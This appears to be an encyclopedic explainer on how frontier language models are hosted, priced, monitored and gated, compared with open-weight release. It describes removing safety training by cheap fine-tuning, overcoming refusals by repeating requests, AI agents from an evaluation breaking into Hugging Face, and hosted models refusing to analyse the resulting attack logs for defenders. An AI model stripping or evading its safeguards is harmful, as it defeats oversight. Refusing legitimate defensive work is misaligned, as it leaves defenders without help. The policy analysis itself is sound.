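# Frontier language models as hosted services: developer control, monitoring and misuse under continuous worldwide access

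## How a hosted language model is delivered and sold

A large language model is a program that produces text, code and other material in answer to written requests. The most capable ones, called frontier models, include OpenAI's GPT-6 family, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A user types a request into an app or website, which sends it over the internet to a data centre. The model runs there, and only the answer comes back.

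The model's weights stay in the data centre. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. They are stored as a very large file of numbers, which the developer produces by training the model. Anyone with the file and strong enough computers can run the model and alter it. Some developers publish the file, which makes theirs an open-weight model. Most frontier developers keep the file and sell the use of the model. Under this arrangement, called hosted access, the model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, and the customer never receives the weights. The company that answers the requests is the provider, which is often the developer but can also be a cloud company such as Amazon.

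Software was delivered this way before language models were. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) places the arrangement within the general move to "software as a service", in which people use a word processor or a social network through a browser without installing a copy. But a language model is an unusually general product. The same service drafts letters, writes software and answers chemistry questions, so the provider learns what a customer wants only when the request arrives.

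### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The app sends the contract and the question over an encrypted connection, along with proof of who is asking. In a consumer app, that proof is a login. Other companies' software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs communicate, and includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying account. The provider's servers check that the account is in good standing and within its limits, and begin measuring usage.

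Next, a safety classifier, a separate automated system, may check whether the request falls into a restricted category. The request then goes to a group of machines that hold the model's weights. Software there splits the text into tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. The model computes how likely each possible next token is, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. This repeats until the answer is complete. Classifiers may also check the answer as it forms, and the provider can cut it off. Finally, the answer goes back to the user, the meter adds its length, and the provider logs the account, the time, the token counts and often the text itself.

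Not all models have the same safeguards. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a summary on deeplearning.ai, Anthropic put safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which it sells to the public, but not on Claude Mythos 5, which it gave to selected partners in June 2026.

The model retains nothing between requests. To continue a conversation, the app or server resends all the earlier messages with each new one. The provider can therefore check the full conversation each time, and an API customer pays for the earlier text again.

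Which company carries out these steps depends on the route. In ChatGPT and the developer's other apps, the developer carries out all of them. With the API, a second company, the API customer, sits between the developer and the user. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023), since superseded, called the customer's product a "Customer Application" and the people using it "End Users". The customer logs those people in, decides what instructions to add to their input, and can do its own filtering and recording. The developer sees the customer's API key but may not know who typed the request.

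Cloud platforms divide the work differently again, and sometimes offer the same model under two arrangements. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division, offered it through Amazon Bedrock, which keeps the customer's data within AWS infrastructure, and also through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates while AWS handles login and billing. The customer's choice between them therefore determines who holds its data. Even so, the developer can attach its own rules to a model. Anthropic has made the later Fable 5.1 a "Covered Model", and AWS (2026) explains that such models carry extra policies on data retention, safety review and access wherever customers obtain them.

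An intermediary passes other people's requests to a hosted model. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) distinguish intermediaries from applications that use a model only to power their own features. Intermediaries have needed OpenAI's approval since 20 November 2026.

| Step | Developer's own app | Developer's API | Cloud platform (Amazon Bedrock) | Intermediary using the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Developer | Customer identifies its users; developer checks the customer's key | Cloud company | Intermediary identifies the users; developer checks the intermediary's key |
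| Metering | Developer | Developer bills the customer | Cloud company | Developer bills the intermediary, which bills its users |
| Checks on requests and answers | Developer | Developer; customer may add its own | Cloud company, under any policies the developer attaches; customer may add its own | Developer; intermediary may add its own or rewrite the request |
| Running the model | Developer | Developer | Cloud company | Developer |
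| Logs | Developer | Developer and customer | Cloud company, under any retention terms the developer attaches | Developer and intermediary |

A single model is usually available through all of these routes at once. Outlook Respawn listed Fable 5 at launch as available through Anthropic's API, the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and programming tools such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Some newer arrangements don't fit neatly into any column. OpenAI's "Sign in with ChatGPT", described in September in *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), lets people use their own ChatGPT allowance inside 16 partners' products. OpenAI knows who the user is, even though the partner runs the interface.

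### Subscriptions and tokens

Individuals mostly use a free tier or pay a monthly subscription for a set allowance of use. Software companies mostly pay by the token. Claude Fable 5.2 has cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens since 9 November 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). At those rates, reading a 10,000-token contract costs 8 cents and writing a 1,000-token summary costs 4 cents. Output tokens cost more because the model can process a request's tokens in parallel but must produce an answer one token at a time.

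Customers pay less to send the same text repeatedly if the provider caches the model's intermediate work on it. The Decoder reported in June that Fable 5's prices per million tokens were $10 for ordinary input, $12.50 to store text for five minutes and $1 to reuse it. At those prices, a customer who asks ten questions in quick succession about a 100,000-token document would pay $10 to send the document afresh each time, but $2.15 to store it once and reuse it nine times.

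Developers also charge more for faster output. Anthropic's fast mode produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the price, and OpenAI's "Ultrafast" tier runs GPT-6 Astra at up to eight times the usual speed for six times the standard price. Subscriptions provide usage allowances instead of charging these rates directly. When Fable 5 launched, its use counted double against the limits of Anthropic's plans. OpenAI's $500 plan gives 25 times the use of its Plus plan, according to 赛博禅心.

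Most users pay nothing. Early in 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and over 50 million subscribers. Some non-subscribers have access through an employer, but for most accounts the provider has no payment details.

### The cost of running one privately

Renting makes sense for most customers even when the weights are free. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated what it takes to run Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill 405 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 in early 2025, and the model needs at least eight. At its original precision of two bytes per parameter, with room for the longest requests it accepts, the minimum rises to twelve. The chips therefore cost between $200,000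 and $300,000, not including servers, electricity and staff.

Hosted use of the same model cost $16 per million output tokens at the time, so the price of the eight chips would have bought 12.5 billion tokens. Few individuals or small firms will ever need that many. A provider can keep its machines busy by sharing them among thousands of customers, while a private owner pays for machines even when they are idle. Private hosting still saves some heavy users money, and Solaiman and colleagues point out that it also keeps sensitive data on the customer's own machines and prevents anyone from changing the model without notice. Some small models run on an ordinary personal computer and don't need such expensive hardware.

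Outsiders cannot do this calculation for the leading closed models. Anthropic, for instance, has not disclosed Fable 5's parameter count. The economics also mean that hosting both widens and restricts access. *2024 NTIA Response* (2024), from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, observes that a managed API makes a model much more widely available, whether or not its weights are public.

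### From internal use to full download

Hosting and publishing are two regions of a longer scale. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels.

| Level | What an outsider can do | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Developer's servers |
| Application only | Use the model through one app or interface | Provider's servers |
| API | Send requests from other software | Provider's servers |
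| API with fine-tuning | Also train an adjusted version for a particular need | Provider's servers |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run them | Any suitable computer |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also download the training data and code, under a licence that limits use | Any suitable computer |
| Fully open | Download everything, with no limits on use | Any suitable computer |

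Their examples range from Google's Flamingo, which outsiders could not use at all, to Meta's Llama 4, which can be downloaded. Between them are Claude 4, offered through an API, and GPT-5, offered with fine-tuning. They use "hosted access" only for the application-only level, but the term better describes that level and both API levels together, because in all three the weights stay on the provider's servers.

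The largest change in the scale comes at the open-weight level, where the developer can no longer withdraw the model. The levels above it in the table differ mainly in how much a customer can build, and they don't account for who the customer is. For example, Claude Mythos 5 is a hosted model that only selected partners may use, but the table doesn't distinguish it from a service open to anyone with a credit card.

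### Structured access

Under what Shevlane calls structured access, the developer lets people use an AI system only on set terms, which it enforces through the software and often through paperwork such as applications and approvals. The terms are meant to prevent harmful use, whether intended or not, and to stop users from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system.

Use controls limit what customers can do with a model. Some are technical, such as training the model to decline certain tasks, and others are procedural. A developer that does not want its model diagnosing patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet customers and reject those who plan to use the model for diagnosis. Controls on modification and reproduction protect the use controls. Keeping the weights on a guarded server is the most obvious example. Usage quotas are another,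 because a rival needs a great many of the model's answers to train a copy on them.

A file of weights can be read and copied like a document, but on the right computer it is also a tool. Shevlane argues that a developer who can only choose which information to disclose will never find a good stopping point, because users will know either too little to run the system or enough to do anything with it. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. They published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users who found a substitute online could use the model without restriction, and the rest could not use it at all. Hosting avoids this dilemma by letting users run the model for certain purposes while the developer keeps the file.

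One objection to hosted access is that it concentrates power in the developer, which has a commercial interest in its own decisions. Shevlane gives two answers. The first is that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, as they do for the sale of alcohol. The second is that publishing a model does not democratise control either, because it lets each user use the model freely but gives nobody a say over how others use it. The second answer is right but does not reduce the developer's power, and the first depends on institutions that somebody would have to build. Under its current usage policies, OpenAI writes the rules, enforces them, hears appeals and grants exceptions to partners case by case.

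### From approving applications to monitoring use

OpenAI published model weights before it offered hosted models. In 2019 it worried that people would use GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, for disinformation. It therefore released the weights in stages, smallest version first: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), this was meant to leave time between releases for analysing risks and benefits.

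The staged release of GPT-2 had mixed results. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. In November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. Staging only gave OpenAI time to look for misuse, because it could not undo any stage. Shevlane classes the release as selective disclosure rather than structured access, because nothing stopped users from modifying the models they downloaded and because limiting a model's size is a crude way to control its use. A smaller model is worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones.

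In June 2020, the company changed course with GPT-3 and offered it only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the revenue would pay for research, the models were too expensive for most organisations to run, and it could respond to misuse by adjusting or ending access. At this stage, OpenAI controlled use through advance approval. Customers had to request access to a private beta, and every application had to pass a production review before going live. Reviewers asked how open-ended the application was, how risky it was, who would use it and what the developer planned to do about misuse. The rules could be very specific. In February 2021, for example, OpenAI clarified in its policy changelog that generators of tweets and Instagram posts were not allowed.

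OpenAI removed this gatekeeping in steps. In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for developers in "supported countries", which it chose itself, but continued to review applications. From 25 October 2022 developers no longer had to wait for a decision. OpenAI's registration form from that period asked for a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of under two minutes. Developers could launch as soon as they submitted it, provided that the application followed the policies and sent an identifier for each end user. On 9 November 2022 OpenAI announced in its changelog that it had ended registration and would instead use "a combination of automated and manual methods to monitor for policy violations".

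A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, gives the company's reason for the change, which is that it would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers". Ending registration clearly reduces friction. The changelog offers no figures on effectiveness, but the claim is plausible because monitoring shows how people actually use an application, including after it has changed, while a reviewer with a short video sees what the developer intends. However, monitoring can catch a bad application only once it is in use, whereas review could stop it before it produced any output.

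ChatGPT opened to the public three weeks later, on 30 November 2022. Under the earlier regime, OpenAI had wanted to stop outside developers from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3 and preferred narrower ones, such as a chatbot that answered only questions about mathematics. ChatGPT was itself open-ended and had no bounded purpose for a reviewer to approve, so OpenAI had to control its use at the level of individual requests and accounts.

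### The scale of use

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports a "collective" audience of 1.2 billion weekly users for the company. Some press reports attributed the whole figure to ChatGPT, including IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), which also reported 2.5 million business customers.

For monitoring, the volume of text matters more than the number of users. Early in 2026, OpenAI's APIs alone were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute. An adult reads roughly 300 tokens a minute, so keeping up would take 50 million people reading day and night. Much of the traffic is earlier text that applications resend with each turn, but even if nine tenths of it were repeated, reading the rest would still take five million people.

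## What a developer keeps by hosting a model instead of publishing its weights

Most of a provider's control over a hosted model comes from every request and answer passing through its servers. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that after release an operator can still monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer can do none of this with that copy.

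### Control by control

A developer that hosts its model can refuse a customer by rejecting an application or closing an account. Someone who holds the weights needs no account, so the developer can restrict them only through the licence, which does not stop the model from running. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although their licence prohibited it.

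A provider can also cap how much each account uses. Someone running a private copy is limited only by hardware, though for the largest models that limit is serious. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model whose weights it published in July 2026. At the early-2025 price of an H100, 64 chips would cost $1.6 million, though users can rent them. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, observes that a "downloadable" model is still far from "usable" for anyone without such machines. But the developer does not set this limit, and it loosens with time. The research group Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less (*Open-weight models*).

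Screening only partly survives publication, and users can remove what remains. The developer can publish its safety classifier alongside the weights, but users don't have to run it. The model's trained tendency to decline harmful requests comes with the download, but users can remove it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples. Toh and Jain cite one team that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and another that needed only about a hundred examples. Fine-tuning through an API can also remove a hosted model's protections, but the provider can detect the attempt and withdraw the fine-tuned model.

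Some attackers would not need to fine-tune a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of leading open-weight models in July 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but testers overcame the refusals by repeating the request a few times. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

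The provider of a hosted model can log requests and see a pattern of abuse build up across many of them, but a developer that publishes its model's weights gets no record of what private copies do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, acknowledges that developers cannot monitor deployments of open-weight models or know when someone has fine-tuned one for malicious ends.

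Without logs or accounts, the developer cannot trace misuse to a person, and it may not even be able to trace a text or image to its model. A provider can add a watermark or identifying tag to each output as the model produces it, but someone running a private copy can skip that step. Users also alter and merge models and upload the results, which others then alter, so it becomes harder at each step to tell who is responsible for what.

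A developer that hosts its model can fix a weakness once for every customer. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a corrected version but, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it. Someone misusing the model has good reason to keep the old version. Honest companies may also be slow to update, and a flaw in a popular model then remains in all the products they have built on it.

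Finally, a host can withdraw a model by switching it off, whereas a publisher can only ask websites to stop distributing the file. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, where users' computers pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central copy to delete. The NTIA, a US government agency that reviewed open-weight models in 2024, noted that people who have downloaded weights can always share them by other means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nevertheless considers takedowns a significant barrier to many casual misusers, and the NTIA expects legal demands to work better against large models, which usually run in commercial data centres.

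### A decision in one direction

A developer that hosts a model can publish its weights later, but it cannot withdraw them once they are published. This is a reason to host first when the risks are uncertain. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. In between, the British and American institutes tested the model and released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. Moonshot could still have withheld the weights at that point, but it chose to publish them.

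A host also learns more from pre-release tests than a publisher does. An evaluation applies to the version tested, and a host serves either that version or a later one that it can test again. After publication, as Toh and Jain argue, other people produce versions that might have failed the same evaluation, and no one has to check them. A useful test of an open-weight model must therefore include deliberate attempts to remove its safeguards.

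### Marginal risk

Hosting a model gives its developer more control, but how much safer that makes anyone else depends on what a misuser could do without the model. The harm that a release adds to what existing tools already allow is usually called marginal risk. If a criminal can already find instructions through a search engine, a model that repeats them adds little risk.

The NTIA counts a risk of publishing weights as marginal only if it exceeds each of three others: the risk from the same kind of model with closed weights, the risk from other technologies and less capable models, and the risk from weights that are already public. The last comparison depends on the date, because each release raises the baseline for the next. The NTIA does not accept this as an excuse for any release that is only slightly worse than the one before. It says that the existence of unsafe open models does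 not make it wise to distribute another.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, one of its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, OpenAI fine-tuned it adversarially to see how dangerous a misuser could make it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports how the model compared with several baselines on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. Two other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

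On that test, publishing the weights gave away nearly all the capability that hosting had protected in the closed model, but it added little to what other open-weight models already offered. OpenAI concluded in its report that the release could add new biological capabilities, and went ahead with it. All of these models are now far behind the frontier, but the same two comparisons, with closed models and with other open-weight models, apply to any release.

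### How long the protection lasts

The estimated benefit of hosting depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that publishing a new model's weights would lead to ten successful attacks a month, or 240 over two years, and that the developer instead hosts the model with safeguards that prevent eight of the ten. Some months later, another company publishes an equally capable open-weight model, and all the attackers switch to it. Hosting prevents eight attacks a month until then and none afterwards.

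| Months until an open-weight model matches it | Attacks prevented | Share of the two-year total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 7% |
| 4 | 32 | 13% |
| 7 | 56 | 23% |
| 12 | 96 | 40% |
| 24 | 192 | 80% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the lag. With a four-month lag, perfect safeguards would prevent 40 attacks instead of 32. One more month of lag would also prevent 40, without any change to the safeguards. A developer can improve its own safeguards, but any competitor with a good enough model can end the lag by publishing its weights.

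The example assumes that the danger stays constant, but in cybersecurity it falls as defenders repair their systems. If repairs halve the number of attacks from the fifth month onwards, publishing at the start leads to 140 attacks over two years, and hosting with a four-month lag leads to 108. Hosting still prevents 32 attacks, but they are now 23 per cent of the total instead of 13, because the protection covers the months when systems are weakest. AISI values the lag because it gives defenders who can use the best closed models time to prepare.

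### The lag in 2026

Several groups have estimated the lag by finding when a closed model first did as well as a given open-weight model. Epoch AI and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used indexes that combine many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks models can complete. AISI concentrated on hacking and returned to the subject in December with *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

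| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka, December | General ability, Amazon Ergo | 175 days |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
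| Epoch AI, October | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

Most of these estimates fall between four and seven months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in early December, is the exception on general ability. Its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Raschka also gives a figure of 93 days, the age of that score on 3 December. The 64-day figure is the relevant one for the calculation above, because Fable 5.1's level of ability was available only from hosts for that long.

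It is less clear that the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and AISI says it has broadly held since then. Epoch AI's average for general ability was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Some of the catching up comes from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers.

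A model can also be close to the frontier overall but far behind in one dangerous skill. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights came out. But in 41 attempts in joint British and American tests that month, it never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in. The best closed models did so in 20 of 41 attempts on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

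Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of that gap within months. AISI found that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, and simulations are easier than real targets defended by people. Still, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos 5, so anyone with enough hardware can now run a model with roughly the same hacking ability.

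Open-weight models can also be cheap to use. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

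These estimates all start from the day a closed model became available. Developers may have had the same capabilities in private before then, so the time between a capability's first appearance and its publication is probably longer. The months before a closed model's launch can also help defenders, if the developer uses them to warn people or share the model with those who need it.

### Who is delayed

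Commey disputes the calculation's assumption that hosting slows only attackers. A state agency or a large criminal group may be able to steal weights, buy access through an intermediary or train a copy on a hosted model's answers, but a small hospital's security staff probably cannot. Withholding the weights may therefore delay defenders longer than the most capable attackers.

In Commey's model, attackers and defenders each look for an adequate substitute for the withheld model and have a constant chance of finding one at any moment, given by a yearly rate λ. The probability of having found one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Publishing the model raises that probability to 1, so it adds e^(−λt). With Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, 61 per cent of the attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute after a year even if the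 model stayed withheld. Publication at that point therefore adds 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders.

This does not show that publishing is better. Opportunistic attackers have few substitutes, so they gain almost the full benefit of a release, and attackers may also do more damage with a model than defenders can prevent. Commey compares four policies, ranging from controlled access to releasing the weights with minimal restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. The rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. In the earlier example, each month that hosting delayed repairs would add five attacks, so a delay of just over six months would cancel the whole benefit of hosting.

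In July 2026, refusals by hosted models delayed Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in by AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation. Its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers using frontier models through commercial APIs, but the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff then finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company. Hugging Face still recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models, and having a vetted self-hosted model ready for work they reject.

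The July incident shows that an open-weight model can help an expert team when hosted ones refuse, but opinions differ on how widely that applies. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In the same article, Papadatos calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Delangue's claim also depends on many less expert defenders using such models, and there is little evidence on that so far.

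### The case for open weights

Besides defence, privacy is a reason to publish weights. A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its records to the developer or a cloud company.

A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer raises prices, changes the model or goes out of business. According to Commey, a US national security memorandum of June 2026 tells agencies to prevent vendors from unilaterally disabling or materially modifying systems that their missions depend on. Agencies may adapt open-weight models where ordinary commercial access is unsuitable. Countries without their own frontier developer have even more reason to want a copy that nobody abroad can switch off.

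People can also adapt open models to needs that large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that is building speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa photograph cassava leaves and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phones without a signal. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model and published its weights, data and code.

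Open weights make research easier to reproduce, since a scientist can return to exactly the same model years later. But researchers cannot repeat the model's training without a full account of its training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included this account, which the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

Many of these benefits don't require the most capable models. The cassava model fits on a phone and would be of little use to a hacker. Toh and Jain would therefore open the weights of the least capable systems, tighten access controls as capability rises, and keep frontier weights from public download. Özcan and colleagues would make each release depend on evidence that its risks are manageable. Such compromises are attractive, but they don't preserve every benefit. Hugging Face needed a model near the frontier to analyse the break-in,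 and a country that wants independence from foreign providers will also want a strong model.

Developers are not neutral judges of whether hosting a model or publishing its weights is safer, because either choice can serve their own interests. Commey notes that hosting protects a developer's subscription revenue and its hold over customers whether or not it improves security, so a developer may restrict access more than is good for society. Publishing can also benefit a developer, by attracting users or undercutting a rival's product, while other people are harmed by misuse.

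### What outside researchers lose

Hosting also makes it harder for outsiders to check what a developer says about its model. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published studies and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access different kinds of research require. A researcher can often test how a model behaves by sending it many requests through an ordinary API. To study how the model might behave after further training, the researcher must be able to fine-tune it. Interpretability research, the study of how a model arrives at its answers, often requires examining and changing the model's internal calculations.

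Researchers told Bucknall and Trager that they had dropped some projects for lack of access, including work on behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. Missing information limited other projects. If a provider does not disclose a model's size or training method, researchers can observe an ability but often cannot explain it. They also cannot repeat an experiment on a model that the provider has replaced.

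Bucknall and Trager propose that providers offer a "research API" through which researchers could see the probability of each possible next token, fine-tune the model, keep using old versions and learn more about how the model was trained. Researchers could also compare families of related models to see what changes with size or fine-tuning. The weights could stay on the provider's servers. Because the service would expose sensitive information, Bucknall and Trager recommend strong security and would reserve the extra functions for trusted researchers working on relevant projects.

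Under that restriction, someone has to decide which researchers to trust, and a provider might favour those who are unlikely to embarrass it. Toh and Jain propose that regulators or national AI safety institutes set the terms of access, including access for auditors. Government evaluators can already get access that the public cannot. AISI and CAISI, for example, tested American closed models with some of the safeguards switched off when comparing them with Kimi K3.

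Independent researchers can also study open-weight models. These lag the leading hosted models by only a few months, so they are now good substitutes for studying many general questions about how advanced models work. However, researchers cannot use them to check a claim about a particular hosted model, such as how often its safeguards fail.

### Ease of use

In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025), Irene Solaiman, head of global policy at Hugging Face, argues that the spread of a capability depends on how easy a model is to use as well as on whether it is published. She distinguishes between available models and accessible ones. Anyone could download Llama 3.1 405B, but many people could not afford to run it. ChatGPT's weights were not available outside OpenAI, yet a person with no technical training could use it within minutes. Her example of misuse is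 the man who used ChatGPT to help plan an attack in which he blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel on 1 January 2025.

Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 100,000 intends serious harm. A hosted service with a billion users would have 10,000 such people, and safeguards that stopped 95 per cent of them would leave 500. An open-weight model that a million people run themselves would have ten, and safeguards would stop none of them. Even if misusers were ten times as common among the open-weight model's users, there would be 100, so the hosted service would still have five times as many successful misusers.

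Even so, the hosted model doesn't necessarily do more harm in total. People who can set up a large model themselves may be more skilled, and a few of them could do more damage than hundreds of novices. People who misuse a hosted model also leave records, which the provider can use to ban them or help the police. Open-weight models can have simple interfaces too. Other companies host them as websites and APIs, and free software makes the smaller ones easier to run at home. Solaiman and colleagues note that such interfaces lower the barrier for malicious users of either kind of model. High running costs can keep some of those users out, but they also exclude poorly funded researchers.

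### Stolen weights

All the controls that come with hosting depend on the weights staying private. A thief who copies them can use them as freely as if the developer had published them, and the developer cannot take the copy back. The risk increases with the number of people who have access to the weights. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked online in March 2023.

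Developers therefore try to limit both who can reach the file and how quickly anyone could copy it out. When Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard in May 2025, it required two people to authorise access to the weights and restricted which programs could run on its staff's machines. It also began limiting the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights. Limiting the flow works because the weights are so much larger than ordinary answers. At one megabyte a second, copying the 405 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B would take more than four days, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic's policy requires stronger security for models with more dangerous capabilities.

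Anthropic aimed that standard mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. A government's intelligence service has more money and patience, and may be able to recruit an employee. It would also have good reason to keep a theft secret. The developer could then keep screening requests and closing accounts without knowing that someone else was running the same model with no restrictions.

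## Who may use the model: accounts, regions, identity checks and tiers

As long as the weights stay private, the provider can choose whom to serve. Almost every user needs an account and has to be in a country that the provider supports. Some customers must also say who owns their company, prove their age or show a passport. A small number go through vetting to get capabilities that the provider withholds from everyone else.

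The evidence from each gate is usually weaker than what the provider wants to know.

| Gate | What the provider learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Someone controls an email address or phone number | Who that person is and what other accounts they have |
| Payment method | The card works | Whether the cardholder is the user |
| Country | Where the connection appears to come from | Where the user actually is |
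| Ownership | Who owns the company on paper | Who really directs it |
| Age | The person checked is probably an adult | Whether a child uses the account afterwards |
| Identity document | The person's face matches a government document | Where they live, whom they work for and what they intend |
| Vetting | The applicant had a good reason for access and adequate security | What each of its employees will do |

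### Accounts and payment

An account proves little about its owner, and the provider often has no card details because most users pay nothing. But the provider can close the account. To stop the owner from opening another, it can limit how many accounts may share a payment card, phone number or device.

A limit on accounts per card or device can't be too strict, because families share cards and pupils share school computers. Suppose a provider allows three accounts per card. Someone with two cards can lose five accounts and still have one left. If the provider instead closes every account linked to a card after one serious violation, that person loses all their accounts after two violations, but so do any relatives who used the same cards. Organised account sellers have many cards and devices, so these limits work mainly against individuals.

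A provider can also impose milder penalties. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, allows the company to warn users or to slow, limit, suspend or end their access. The policy governs how Claude is used by everyone who submits text to it, including people who reach it through a cloud company or another firm's product. Separate rules determine who may have access.

### Countries and company owners

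Anthropic publishes a list of the countries where it offers Claude, and Russia and China are not on it. A provider can estimate a user's country from their internet address, but a virtual private network (VPN) makes the connection appear to come from somewhere else. A company can also get around a country list by setting up a subsidiary abroad.

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the company's regional restrictions to any business whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction, wherever it operates. This includes businesses more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those places. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that the ban could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

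The ban depends on control as well as the percentage owned. Suppose a Chinese group owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 70 per cent of a start-up in Singapore. Multiplying the two shares gives the group only 42 per cent of the start-up. But the group controls the holding company, which controls the start-up, so the ban covers the start-up.

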